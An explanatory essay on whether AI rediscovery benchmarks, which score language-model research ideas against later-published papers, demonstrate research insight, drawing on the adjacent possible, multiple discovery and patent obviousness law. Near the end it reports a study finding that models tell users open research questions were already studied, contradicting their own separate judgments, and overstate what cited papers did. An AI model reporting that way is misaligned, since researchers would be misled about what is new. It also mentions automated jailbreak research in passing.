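# Does rediscovering a field's next findings show research insight?

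## What a rediscovery score measures, and the objection to it

A rediscovery test measures how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system anticipates scientific research. Testers give the system a field's literature up to a certain date, ask it for research ideas, and count how many resemble what researchers published afterwards. Most systems tested today are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text. They often have added software that lets them search papers and revise their drafts.

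The practice is older than language models. By 1987 a program called BACON had recovered the forms of well-known scientific laws from tables of numbers, as King (2026) recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey by a builder of early robot scientists. Testers now use whatever a whole field published last year instead of a few famous equations.

Testers use past research because a new idea may take years to evaluate. If a system knows nothing later than 2023, testers can score its ideas about 2024 research today. *BackTrend* (2026), a test in which systems must recover the early signs of research topics that later matured, gives this reason for working backwards.

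### The parts of a test

The system should have seen no literature published after the cut-off date. This applies both to the papers the tester supplies and to the text the underlying model learned from. The tester fully controls the papers, but can control the training text only by choosing a model whose data end early enough. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *MOOSE-Chem*, where they tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with training data up to October 2023, on 51 chemistry and materials papers that first appeared online in 2024.

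Tests differ a good deal in how much help they give the system before it makes its proposals. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) gave it the recent literature on one of 52 machine-learning topics and asked for up to five ranked ideas, each with a problem and an approach. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh et al., 2026) gave it the earlier papers that one particular future paper drew on most, and asked for the future paper's title and abstract.

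The answer key is the set of findings published after the cut-off. For Ajith and colleagues' task, it is a single abstract. For Li and colleagues', it is every paper on the topic from a window of almost four months, 313 papers on average. Later papers also repeat old results, which a careful tester has to keep out of the key. In *Temporal Backtesting for Literature-Based Scientific Discovery with LLM Agents*, Rangelov (2026) built a check that separates a paper's own findings from its restatements of work done before the cut-off.

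A hit is a proposal that a judge, usually another language model, accepts as a match for something in the answer key. Li and colleagues' judge gives three marks from 0 to 3: P for agreement on the problem, M for agreement on the method, and S for how specifically the later paper carries out the idea. A proposal scores a hit when P + M ≥ 5 and S ≥ 2. In their worked example, a forecast about automated "jailbreaks" (conversations that trick a model into breaking its safety rules) scored a hit against a paper whose system chose among seven ready-made attacks. The same forecast scored a miss, with S one mark lower, against a paper whose system worked out its own strategies.

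Other testers grade how close a proposal comes to the real finding, without setting a threshold for a hit. Yang and colleagues give 0 to 5 points according to how many of the real hypothesis's key points a proposal covers and uses in the same way. Ajith and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10. In one of their examples, the target was a September 2025 paper that finds a direction in a language model's internal activity which signals that the supplied text doesn't contain the answer to a question. Working from the same six earlier papers, GPT-4o proposed a general framework for handling questions with false assumptions, and got 4. An agent built on GPT-5, with a later cut-off and access to the wider literature, proposed finding "answerability directions" inside the model and using them to make it abstain, and got 9. GPT-4o's proposal has the right topic but a different idea, so whether it counts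 as a hit depends on where the tester sets the threshold. People find these judgments hard too. When eight annotators judged idea–paper pairs for an earlier version of Li and colleagues' test, their agreement on a core set was 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The rediscovery score sums up the verdicts, and there are several ways to do the sum. An invented case shows them side by side.

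Suppose a small research community wants to make a cheap sodium battery last longer. By the end of 2024, its papers show that one salt, additive A, greatly extends the battery's life at room temperature and another, additive B, helps somewhat less. Several groups have begun testing in the cold. The tester sets the cut-off at 31 December 2024 and collects five proposals. Over the next six months, the community publishes three papers. Paper X reports that additive A loses most of its effect below freezing. Paper Y reports that A and B together work better than either alone. Paper Z reports that the batteries fail mainly because glue in the casing slowly releases acid, which nobody had suspected.

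| The system's proposal | Closest later paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Test additive A below freezing | X | Hit |
| Combine additives A and B | Y | Hit |
| Look for better additives | Y, which has already earned the system a hit | Miss |
| Replace the liquid in the battery with a gel | None | Miss |
| Check whether the membrane sheds particles that damage the electrodes | Z, but with another part and another cause | Miss |

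Two of the five proposals are hits, so the system's precision is 40%. It anticipated two of the three papers, so its coverage is 67%. It scores 100% on what Li and colleagues call Hit@5, which records only whether at least one of five proposals succeeded. All three scores fairly describe the same performance.

The table doesn't show how specific, promising or original each forecast was. "Look for better additives" would match almost any paper in the field, and it counts as a miss only because the tester credits each paper once. Li and colleagues found that their broadest forecasts matched about twice as often as their narrowest. The gel may be an excellent idea that a laboratory publishes in 2027, but the answer key includes nothing after June 2025, so it scores zero, as a bad idea would. Anyone who had read the latest papers could have written down both hits. A second system that proposed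 the acid in the glue and four failures would have a precision of 20% and a coverage of 33%, half the first system's score on each, though many battery researchers would rather have its one hit than the first system's two.

### Two conclusions from one number

People who report a high score tend to draw one of two conclusions from it, and sometimes slide from one to the other.

One conclusion from a high score is that the system predicts its field. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that built *PreScience* with the University of Chicago, presents forecasting as "a meaningful test of how deeply AI systems grasp the dynamics of science". Besides ideas, these dynamics include who will work with whom, which earlier papers they will build on, and how many citations the result will collect. A well-connected journal editor might predict all this very well without ever having had an original idea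 in the field. Li and colleagues deliberately draw only this conclusion. They treat a match with a later paper as a proxy and note that a matched idea may be an incremental continuation of existing work.

The other conclusion is that the system has research insight, the ability to come up with the kind of ideas scientists get credit for. Yang and colleagues infer from their results, in what they call a bold assumption, that language models may already connect pieces of knowledge in ways no scientist has recognised. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, *ResearchBench*, on 1,386 papers from twelve disciplines and described the models as "research hypothesis mines", able to produce innovative hypotheses at scale with little human involvement.

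Both teams reason in the same way. In one part of each test, the model had to pick out, from a set of earlier papers, the ones that had inspired the real discovery. The teams count a paper as an inspiration only if nobody had yet connected it with the research question, so a model that picks it out seems to know of a connection that nobody else knew. But the cut-off guarantees, at best, that nobody had *published* the connection. A paper that comes out in January 2024 reports work that its authors had thought of well before, and several other groups may have been working on the same idea. The cut-off also doesn't show whether the connection was hard to see.

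Rangelov treats a rediscovery in his system as a control, a sign that the method works, and draws neither conclusion. He cares about the list of open predictions that someone could still test. His latest run produced 88 predictions, of which 5 were rediscoveries and 66 were open candidates.

### The objection

The objection concerns the step from a high score to research insight. Laid out as an argument, it has four premises:

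1. The answer key holds only what the field went on to publish.
2. Most of what a field publishes next lies close to what it already knows, and public signals are enough to predict it.
3. So a system can earn a high score by extrapolation, that is, by carrying forward the field's visible trends, its recent papers and the known interests of its active researchers.
4. Research insight requires more than extrapolation.

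Therefore a high rediscovery score does not show research insight.

The argument assumes that the model was not trained on any text from after the cut-off, and that the judge matched proposals to papers fairly. If either assumption fails, the score is unreliable for a different reason: the system had memorized the answer, or the judge counted false hits.

The conclusion denies only that the score is good evidence of insight; the system may still have it. The strength of the evidence depends on the chance that a system with insight reaches the score, divided by the chance that a mere extrapolator does. Suppose nine in ten systems with insight would reach it. If eight in ten extrapolators would too, the score barely raises the odds in favour of insight, multiplying them by 9/8. If only one in ten extrapolators would, it multiplies them by nine. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise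 3, which is a quantitative claim. An extrapolator might be able to score 40% on a given test but not 80%.

Premise 1 is close to true by construction. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out research by themselves, notes that every test of this type needs a documented target, so a new idea with no later paper to match cannot be scored. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) raises a related concern, that a fixed answer key may penalise departures from the target paper that make scientific sense. It therefore gives an agent 50 for producing evidence as strong as the paper's, and more for stronger evidence. This weakens premise 1 considerably, but only for agents that run the analysis and submit results, because a proposal alone has no evidence to compare.

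Premise 2 is an empirical claim about how research moves. Theorists have long held that most new things come from the adjacent possible, the region one step away from what already exists. *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (2026) provides a rough measure. It extracted the pairs of entities that occurred in the conclusions of 236,057 biomedical papers from after its cut-off, and found that 25.72% of the pairs were novel. The share of familiar pairs, roughly three in four, probably makes the literature look more predictable than it is, because a paper can report something quite unexpected about a familiar pair.

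The same work bears on premise 3. Its system, ForeSCITE, extrapolates the direction of a line of research and writes hypotheses from the point it reaches. Some of the new pairs it produced appeared in later papers. The pairs became more novel the further it extrapolated, but later papers confirmed the largest share at middling distances. We would expect this pattern if the objection is right, but it doesn't show how much of any particular score extrapolation can explain.

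Some people who build such tests already accept much of this. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) uses resemblance to later papers as a target for improving research proposals. According to its discussion, the approach suits incremental work that recombines recent literature but is a poor fit for transformative ideas, since the most novel proposals are "by definition those least anticipated". In slow-moving fields, the discussion adds, a landmark idea can take five years or more to spread, so a short window would undervalue it.

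Premise 4 depends on what insight is, and the critics agree on this less than they seem to. King's claim that rediscovery "does not establish scientific creativity" resembles the objection's conclusion, but his stated reason is that the answer may have been in the training data, the literature or the design of the test. That is the leakage problem, which the four premises set aside. He also holds that recombining known facts can be creative, as long as the system makes a contribution that changes what people can predict, explain or do. Someone who agrees with him might accept the first three premises but not the fourth.

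There are three main replies. First, most human research also stays close to existing work, so denying that a machine has insight on that ground may mean denying it of most scientists. Second, testers can correct a score for obviousness, for instance by subtracting the score of a simple method that just repeats a recent paper. Third, some of the findings that systems have rediscovered were leaps when people first made them. Premise 2 allows for this, since it covers only most of what a field publishes.

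## The adjacent possible and simultaneous discovery

Premise 2 claims that a field's next findings are mostly close to existing knowledge and that they are predictable. Stuart Kauffman, the theoretical biologist who introduced the phrase "the adjacent possible", did not infer the second claim from the first, though the phrase makes that inference easy.

### What Kauffman meant

In *Kauffman's Law*, Kauffman (2004) defines the adjacent possible for a network of chemical reactions as the set of new molecules that can form directly from those that exist now. Suppose a pond contains substances P and Q, which react to form R. Then R is in the adjacent possible. Another substance, S, forms only when R reacts with P, so S is outside the adjacent possible until some R exists. The adjacent possible therefore changes each time a new kind of molecule forms. Kauffman also proposed a law, though he said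 he was very unsure of it, that the biosphere advances into the adjacent possible, on average, as fast as it can sustain.

A chemist with a complete list of molecules and reactions could write down every new molecule one reaction away. In his talk *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman (2003) argues that no one can do the equivalent for living things. He starts from Darwin's point that each part of an organism has effects besides the one for which natural selection favoured it. A heart, for example, pumps blood but also makes sounds. In an unusual environment, a side effect may turn out to be useful, and selection then favours the part for that effect. Kauffman's example is an imaginary squirrel called Gertrude, whose loose flaps of skin were useless until an owl attacked and she jumped and glided away.

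Asked whether anyone could have said beforehand that the flaps could work as wings, Kauffman answers, "Well, maybe," but he thinks no one could list all the side effects that might one day prove useful. He thinks the same of technology, where the Romans had machines for throwing heavy rocks but no idea of cruise missiles. In his view, what exists makes the next thing possible without determining what it will be. He calls this "enablement" in the title of a 2012 paper with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, "No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the ...", which Solving for Pattern's *Stuart Kauffman* (2013) names among his key sources.

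Research has steps of both kinds. In the invented battery field, combining additives is like the chemical network. Ten salts give 45 pairs, and a student could list them in an afternoon. The acid from the glue is more like the sound of the heart. The glue had always released the acid, and one inexpensive measurement would have revealed it, but nobody had a reason to count it among the things that affect a battery's life.

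However, Kauffman's argument weakens premise 2 only to a limited extent. He argues that nobody can list the whole adjacent possible, but a forecaster only has to name a good share of what comes next. How large that share could be depends on how a field explores the possibilities around it.

### An urn that grows

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, turned Kauffman's picture into a small mathematical model. They started from a classic device of probability theory, Pólya's urn, in which the colours that come up become more common. In their version the urn holds everything possible at the moment, and the sequence of drawn balls is what actually happens. Each turn has three steps:

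1. Draw a ball at random and record its colour.
2. Put it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour.
3. If that colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a brand-new colour.

The extra balls in step 2 stand for reinforcement: a subject that people have taken up is one they are likely to take up again. Step 3 is the adjacent possible expanding. Take ρ = 2 and ν = 1, and start with one red ball and one blue. Four draws might go like this:

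| Draw | Colour | Balls added | Urn afterwards | Chance that the next draw is a new colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red (new) | 2 red, 1 green, 1 yellow | 3 red, 1 blue, 1 green, 1 yellow | 3/6 |
| 2 | Red | 2 red | 5 red, 1 blue, 1 green, 1 yellow | 3/8 |
| 3 | Green (new) | 2 green, 1 white, 1 black | 5 red, 3 green, 1 blue, 1 yellow, 1 white, 1 black | 4/12 |
| 4 | Red | 2 red | 7 red, 3 green, 1 blue, 1 yellow, 1 white, 1 black | 4/14 |

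White could not have come up in the first three draws, because no white ball was in the urn until someone drew green.

The growth law follows from counting. Suppose the urn began with N₀ balls, and t draws have produced D different colours. Each novelty uses up one undrawn colour and brings in ν + 1 others, so N₀ + νD colours are still waiting. The urn as a whole holds N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt balls. The chance of a novelty is the ratio of the two, which gives the rate at which D grows:

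dD/dt = (N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt)

When ρ is larger than ν, D eventually becomes much smaller than t, and the right-hand side is approximately νD/(ρt), which gives D ∝ t^(ν/ρ). With the values in the table, D grows as the square root of t, so a hundred times as many draws produce about ten times as many novelties. When ν is larger than ρ, D grows in proportion to t and novelties never become rarer. When the two are equal, D grows as t/log t. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017), a later paper on the same model, contrasts it with an older urn by Hoppe, in which new colours appear but don't make others possible, and D grows only logarithmically.

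Tria and colleagues compared the model with records of words in books, songs people played online, edits to Wikipedia and tags on websites. In each, the number of distinct items grew as a power of the record's length, with exponents from 0.45 for books to 0.78 for tags. Related items also clustered in time more than after a random reshuffle. None of these records concerns scientific findings, and the team offers the extension to innovation as speculation. The model also leaves out how people make new things, which the team puts in a "black box".

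Even so, the model is a clean test of whether closeness makes novelties predictable. A forecaster who can see every ball in the urn has a fuller view than any scientist has of a field. After the third draw, she can predict that the next colour will probably be a familiar one, and her best single guess is red, at 5 in 12. But if the next colour is new, it is equally likely to be blue, yellow, white or black. Once 100 colours have come up, 102 new ones are in the urn, and she has less than a 1% chance of naming the next new colour correctly. Naming it gets harder as more colours come up, even though every new colour in the model is, by construction, exactly one step away.

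The team's second version gives the forecaster some information about which new colour will come next. It groups balls into families. After each draw, it keeps the full weight of the last ball's close relatives and multiplies the weight of all the others by a number η between 0 and 1. One of the team's simulations uses η = 0.3. Suppose 102 colours are waiting and the last ball drawn was a new colour. At most three of the waiting colours are its close relatives: the two it brought in and the one that entered the urn alongside it. If all three are waiting, each has about a 3% chance of being the next new colour, compared with 1% if all the weights were equal. If η were 0.01, each would have a 25% chance, and a forecaster who named all three would be right three times in four.

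So how well she can forecast depends on how strongly attention stays on whatever came up last, which η measures. Premise 2 holds only if η is low in science or something else favours a few neighbours over the rest. The distance to the next finding is the same for all neighbours, so it cannot favour any of them.

### Twins in the history of science

Another argument for premise 2 comes from history. When several people independently make the same finding at about the same time, it seems to result more from the state of the field than from any one person's thinking. Sociologists call such cases multiple discoveries, or multiples.

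In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 simultaneous discoveries. Kelly (2010) reports in *Convergence* that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. At least six men each claimed to be the one who applied electricity to the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They also held that nobody can know inventions in advance, so the best-known advocates of inevitability rejected the predictability that premise 2 needs.

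The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, suggests that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are working on the problem. He noted that people had been rediscovering this idea for centuries. In a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he made the stronger claim that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. His evidence included Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished that others later rediscovered. Merton still thought genius mattered, because one great scientist does the work of many lesser ones and so speeds up discovery.

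"In principle" makes the claim hard to test. A discovery made by two people confirms it, and when only one person makes a discovery, a defender can say that a second would have made it too. Lists of simultaneous discoveries don't settle the matter either. As Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?*, they show that such discoveries occur but not how often, because nobody has counted the discoveries made only once. Simultaneous discoveries are also easier to find among famous ones, which leave more biographies to search and attract more people in the first place.

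It is also hard to agree on what counts as the same discovery. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, asks only that the theories or inventions be "similar". INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, written by a researcher who built a better method, reports that critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about this. Hindsight also distorts judgment. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* describes how the mind lines up the coincidences behind a surprising result and concludes that the discovery was "in the air". Ideas that were within reach but never occurred to anyone leave no trace.

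Later researchers have tried to measure how often simultaneous discovery happens, and Clancy collects their results. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% already knew that someone had beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, about 2.5% of projects are eventually scooped. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data. Structural biologists deposit protein structures in a shared databank, usually in confidence until they publish, so researchers can later identify teams that unknowingly solved the same protein. This happened with 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Michaël Bikard, who wrote the INSEAD article, searched for pairs of papers that later work regularly cites side by side and found 10,927 among the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, a biomedical database. His method misses little-cited work, so that tiny share is a lower bound. About 0.02%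 of US patents are involved in disputes over who invented something first.

If a scientist drops an idea and the chance of someone else publishing it stays at 2–3% a year, Clancy estimates a 54–67% chance that nobody will publish it within twenty years. At 10% a year, that falls to 12%. He thinks important ideas may well be nearer the higher rate, since proteins that two teams solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hill and Stein could also predict a protein's importance from facts available before anyone began work on it. The proteins that looked most promising drew far more teams, and the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

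This supports premise 2 for findings whose importance a field can see beforehand. Several groups are probably pursuing such a finding, and an outsider who reads the field's papers can tell what they are looking for. Clancy worries about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people look for those, and if one of them gives up, the idea may go undiscovered for a long time.

However, a low rate of twins is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it seems, because scientists avoid problems that someone else has claimed. Any structural biologist could have listed the unsolved proteins, yet 97% of those in Hill and Stein's data were each solved by only one team. A low rate shows that few teams pursued the same problem, which can happen even when the problem is obvious.

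Showing that discoveries are inevitable would take stronger evidence. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on technology, points out that the proof would be to rerun history and get the same inventions in roughly the same order. The closest history has come to such a rerun was when politics split scientists into two camps. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Paper titles on the two sides grew less similar with each year of the war.

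Clancy also retells a Cold War story about the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been thinking about a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. The Americans and Soviets had started with much the same knowledge but taken different next steps. Clancy leaves open whether Americans had also proved the most important Soviet theorems, so the two communities may still have agreed on the biggest results.

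### Reachable, likely, obvious, inevitable

The objection draws on four properties that a finding can have, and it tends to treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

| Property | A finding has it when | It depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | One step leads to it from what already exists | Existing knowledge and tools |
| Likely | Someone will probably publish it within a stated time | How many people work nearby, and on what |
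| Obvious | Most competent people in the field would name it if asked | What they know and usually consider |
| Inevitable | Someone would find it sooner or later, whoever dropped out | How many independent routes lead to it |

A finding can be reachable, obvious or likely to appear at a given time without being all three. When internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits a second, sharing videos online was an obvious idea, but nobody could do it. Tria and colleagues use this as their example of an innovation too far ahead of its time. The structure of an unsolved protein is an obvious and reachable finding, but any particular one is unlikely to appear in a particular month.

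Charles Darwin set out the theory of natural selection in an essay in 1844 but left it unpublished. In 1858, while he was writing up the theory at length, he received a letter from Alfred Russel Wallace that proposed the same idea (Generalist Academy, 2019). Darwin's friends had Wallace's paper and part of the 1844 essay presented together. The joint paper attracted no interest, according to the Wikipedia article *Multiple discovery*.

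Natural selection was plainly reachable by 1844, since Darwin had reached it. Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food, and so had many other educated people. But the theory was not obvious, or other naturalists would have published it widely. A rediscovery test with a cut-off at the end of 1844 and a ten-year answer key would have scored natural selection as a miss, because the theory was not published until 1858. With a cut-off at the end of 1857, the same proposal would have been a hit within a year, though the idea was equally true and equally good at both dates.

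Wallace's independent discovery doesn't make the idea obvious either. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 naturalists know enough to find it and that each independently has a 1 in 500 chance of doing so within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 86%, and the chance that two or more do is 59%. The field would probably find the idea, and probably more than once, even though about 499 of every 500 qualified people would miss it.

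This is why historians can call natural selection a multiple discovery and still credit both Darwin and Wallace with insight. A critic who takes simultaneous discovery as a sign that no insight was needed has to either withdraw that credit or explain why a machine should be treated differently. It is better to ask how many people with the same materials failed to make the discovery.

In Don Swanson's case, by contrast, the materials were in print but hardly anyone could see them together. Swanson, an information scientist, believed that specialization leaves discoveries unmade in published papers because the people who read one half of the evidence never read the other. Some Are Useful's *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* describes how he set out to show this. One body of papers reported that fish oil improves blood circulation, and another dealt with Raynaud's syndrome,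 a circulatory disorder in which the fingers react badly to cold. In 1986 Swanson proposed that fish oil might relieve the symptoms.

When some papers connected A with B and others connected B with C, he looked for a connection between A and C that nobody had reported. Here A was fish oil, B was circulation and C was Raynaud's. He did this with limited knowledge of the disease or of medicine in general, according to Shutz's *Columbus and a Sea of Blue Ideas*, a librarian's blog post. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a clinical trial in 1989, which Some Are Useful counts as confirming the link. One trial is weak evidence for a treatment, but it is enough to distinguish this proposal from an arbitrary pairing of two topics.

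The problem with the method is the number of links it produces. If papers tie a disease to 50 processes in the body, and each process to 200 substances, that disease alone has up to 10,000 candidates. Swanson needed some way to pick one. He had Raynaud's himself. He also had migraines, and two years later he proposed magnesium for them. Clinical trials also supported that suggestion. Later researchers tried to recover the fish-oil link by computer, from how often words occur together, and noted that picking it out took prior knowledge. Some of them concluded that the method is mainly useful for gathering evidence for a hunch one already has.

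The link was as close to existing knowledge as a finding can be, since both halves were already published, but neither research community would have called it obvious. A forecaster could not have found it by extending trends, because the trends in each literature led further into its own subject. We don't know whether the discovery was inevitable, though another doctor might have tried fish oil on cold hands for other reasons.

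Public text can sometimes be used to predict where a field is heading. In 2019 Tshitoyan and colleagues ranked materials by how similarly their names and the word "thermoelectric" (able to turn heat into electricity) were used in 3.3 million abstracts. They repeated the ranking using only the papers published up to each of several past years. Within the next five years, a top-50 material was eight times as likely as a random material to be studied as a thermoelectric, and three times as likely as a random one with a suitable electronic structure. Methods that also track who works with whom can improve such predictions.

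Less of premise 2 therefore survives than first appeared. Most new findings are one step from existing knowledge, but that is nearly true by definition and doesn't help a forecaster choose among the possible steps. The next findings are somewhat predictable when many groups are visibly chasing the same result, or when a ranking like Tshitoyan's has a record of success, but not just because they are close to existing knowledge. A critic who wants premise 2 to support premise 3 has to show how much of a particular answer key someone could have named from reading the field's earlier papers.

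## What could count as research insight

Premise 4 holds that research insight requires more than extrapolation. People who argue about it mean at least four different things by insight:

- being early, that is, proposing a finding before the field does
- being unexpected to competent peers
- choosing a question that others missed
- understanding why a finding holds, so that it leads to further findings

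Premise 4 is plainly false under one of these definitions and close to true under another. A rediscovery score can detect some of these kinds of insight much better than others.

### Being early

Research insight could mean reaching a finding before others publish it. Darwin's theory of natural selection fits this definition, since he set it out in an essay fourteen years before anyone published it, and it clearly took insight. A rediscovery score measures this kind of earliness almost directly, because a hit is a proposal that matches a paper the system has never seen.

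Being first to a design that others later reach does not always show insight, as the US Supreme Court's 2007 opinion in *KSR v. Teleflex* illustrates (reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property). In the 1990s carmakers were replacing the cable between accelerator and engine with a computer, which needs an electronic sensor to detect the pedal's position. Steven Engelgau designed a pedal that drivers could move closer or further away, with such a sensor on its fixed pivot, and swore that he had done so by February 1998. KSR won a General Motors order in 2000 and then added a sensor to an adjustable pedal of its own. Although Engelgau was earlier, the Court held his patent claim invalid because an ordinary pedal designer would have seen the benefit of adding such a sensor to an adjustable pedal.

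If insight meant only reaching a finding before the field does, premise 4 would be false, because anyone who extended a trend faster than the field would have insight. People who say a system has insight usually mean something harder to achieve.

### Being unexpected to competent peers

A hit counts the same whether everybody or nobody else would have thought of it. To tell the two apart, a tester needs a definition of "unexpected", and patent law has a detailed one. US law refuses a patent if the invention would have been obvious, at the time, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. To decide this, a court establishes what people already knew, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary worker is. In a case about pedals, the trial court defined an ordinary worker as someone with an undergraduate degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience, and familiarity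 with pedal controls.

The Supreme Court described this imaginary worker as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can fit several patents together like pieces of a puzzle and use a part for something its designer never intended. Comparing a system with this worker is more demanding than comparing it with a simple baseline, because a system could easily outscore a method that repeats a recent paper and still propose nothing that a competent researcher wouldn't.

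The Court also said that for an invention to be "obvious to try", there must be a known need and a finite number of identified, predictable solutions. The USPTO manual's *Examples of Basic Requirements of a Prima Facie Case of Obviousness* (2024) adds that the worker must have a reasonable expectation of success. Engelgau's pedal met these conditions. The car industry wanted electronic pedals, and designers had to choose where to put the sensor. An earlier patent advised against the footpad, where movement wears out the wires, and the pivot was the most obvious part that stayed still.

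In the invented battery field, combining additives A and B is obvious to try, because each already works alone. Any competent researcher would also have tested A below freezing, but one who expected it to work there would have been wrong, because it lost most of its effect. The system scored a hit by proposing the test, without having to predict the outcome. A judge who grades proposals may therefore miss whatever was surprising about the result.

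The battery in *United States v. Adams* (1966) fits the definition. Adams used electrodes of magnesium and cuprous chloride, and plain water where other batteries used acid. People knew each of the components, but the literature warned that such a combination was risky and impractical. It worked unexpectedly well, and the Court held that it was not obvious. A forecaster who extrapolated from that literature would have been unlikely to propose it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* describes a recent AI result of the same kind, in which a general-purpose language model went in the opposite direction from the one people expected and disproved something the mathematician Paul Erdős had believed.

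The patent definition can count a lucky guess as insight, because courts judge what the patent claims, and the inventor's motive and purpose are not decisive. Suppose a program lists all 10,000 substances that the literature links indirectly to a disease, and a trial later confirms one that no doctor would have named. The proposal was unexpected, but the program had no more reason to make it than the other 9,999. A score that counts misses would show this, since the program's precision is 0.01%.

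Extrapolation can also produce unexpected results without luck. One of the top materials in Tshitoyan's ranking may be one that no chemist would have suggested. If insight means surprising one's peers, premise 4 fails here, because the surprise came from pure extrapolation. A critic could answer that the ordinary worker should be assumed to have the ranking too, which would make its top entries obvious. But then what counts as unexpected would change whenever the field's tools improve.

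To detect unexpected findings, a tester could ask a panel of researchers, at the cut-off, what they expected next, and give more credit for hits that none of them named. Courts also use evidence that is easier to gather, namely whether other people had tried and failed, and whether the field had long felt the need for a solution. The Intrinsic Perspective likewise counts it in the model's favour that people had already spent time on the problem without solving it.

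### Why findings look obvious afterwards

People who decide whether a finding was obvious usually know the finding already, and patent examiners always do. A guide from the law firm Finnegan says examiners must "step back in time" to just before the invention. A cut-off date is meant to put an AI system in the same position. An older edition of the patent office's rules, reproduced in Wiki Law School's *MPEP 2142*, says hindsight is "often difficult to avoid". Examiners must put the invention out of their minds to judge whether it was obvious, but keep it in mind to compare it with earlier work.

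Someone who already knows a finding doesn't have to consider the alternatives. Suppose a new finding connects two of the 300 papers on a topic. A reader who hears about it afterwards considers one pair of papers and sees that the connection makes sense. Before the finding, a researcher had 44,850 possible pairs to consider, many of which may have looked just as sensible.

In the pedal case, the Supreme Court warned against the "temptation to read into the prior art the teachings of the invention". It also rejected the appeal court's remedy, a strict rule that some earlier source or known problem must have given a reason for the exact combination, and said that common sense counts too. The lower courts had the same documents, but the trial court found the pedal obvious and the appeal court thought the case needed a full trial, partly because an expert had called the design "simple, elegant,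 and novel".

A critic who compares a correct prediction with the published paper and calls it the field's obvious next step already knows the answer, so hindsight may make the step look more obvious than it was. The safest remedy is to collect judgments of obviousness before the findings are known.

Language models are also biased judges of whether research is new. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested models on 40 research questions from highly rated papers accepted at a machine-learning conference. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and he kept the answering papers out of the models' searches. He asked each model, as a researcher might, "Has the following research question already been studied?" In a separate session, he gave it the same evidence and required a YES or NO. Two other AI models labelled each ordinary answer "studied", "hedged"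 or "open". The reporting gap is the percentage of NO judgments minus the percentage of ordinary answers labelled "open".

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, correctly judged 98% of the questions unstudied but said so plainly in 8% of its ordinary answers, a gap of 90 points. The six leading systems had gaps of 30 to 90 points. In one case, GPT-6 Sol replied "Yes—substantially" to a question about predicting which personal information people will share, though it separately estimated a 30% chance that an earlier study existed. The paper it cited had tested different privacy settings and used far more data on each person.

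The systems made the opposite error much less often. When Zyskind supplied the paper that answered a question, they reported the earlier study plainly in 88–100% of answers. Their mistakes on open questions came largely from exaggerating how much related papers had done. They claimed 43 times that a cited paper had answered all or nearly all of a conference question. Of these claims, 34 were wrong, and the systems rejected 31 of the 34 when they checked the papers separately. On another set of open questions, replacing the closest paper with one that shared only the topic cut hedged answers from 61% to 33%. More capable models judged more accurately but also had larger gaps, with a correlation of +0.81 between capability and gap across 22 models.

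This bias concerns overlap with earlier work, which is related to hindsight but different. Another of Zyskind's experiments comes closer to hindsight. He gave the models ideas from papers submitted to a conference in 2022 and 2023, and asked whether each idea had already been studied as of the submission date. The models classified 58% of the ideas that reviewers had rated most novel as already studied, compared with 28% of the least novel. They were probably recalling the papers the ideas came from. In a separate check, they named a paper that might have addressed the idea for 72% of the most novel ideas and 33% of the least novel.

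If a tester asked a model in ordinary words how original each hit was, the answers would therefore probably favour the objection. Asking for a YES or NO, or building the answer from the model's separate checks, reduces the problem. The second method raised the rate at which Astra plainly reported open questions as open from 8% to 95%. But neither method measures insight, because an unstudied question may still be obvious. Most of Zyskind's questions also come from machine learning, and AI models did the labelling.

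### Choosing a question others missed

Sometimes the hard part is noticing that there is a problem. The stomach drug omeprazole, sold as Prilosec, needs a coating to keep it from breaking down before it reaches the right part of the body. Its maker discovered that the usual coating was damaging the drug, and put another layer between the two. Extra layers were common in pill-making, and this one was easy to add. According to the USPTO manual, the courts nevertheless found the pill non-obvious, because nobody had recognised the damage and so nobody had a reason to prevent it. The manual adds that the extra layer might well have been obvious to anyone who knew of the damage. The glue acid in the invented battery field is a similar case.

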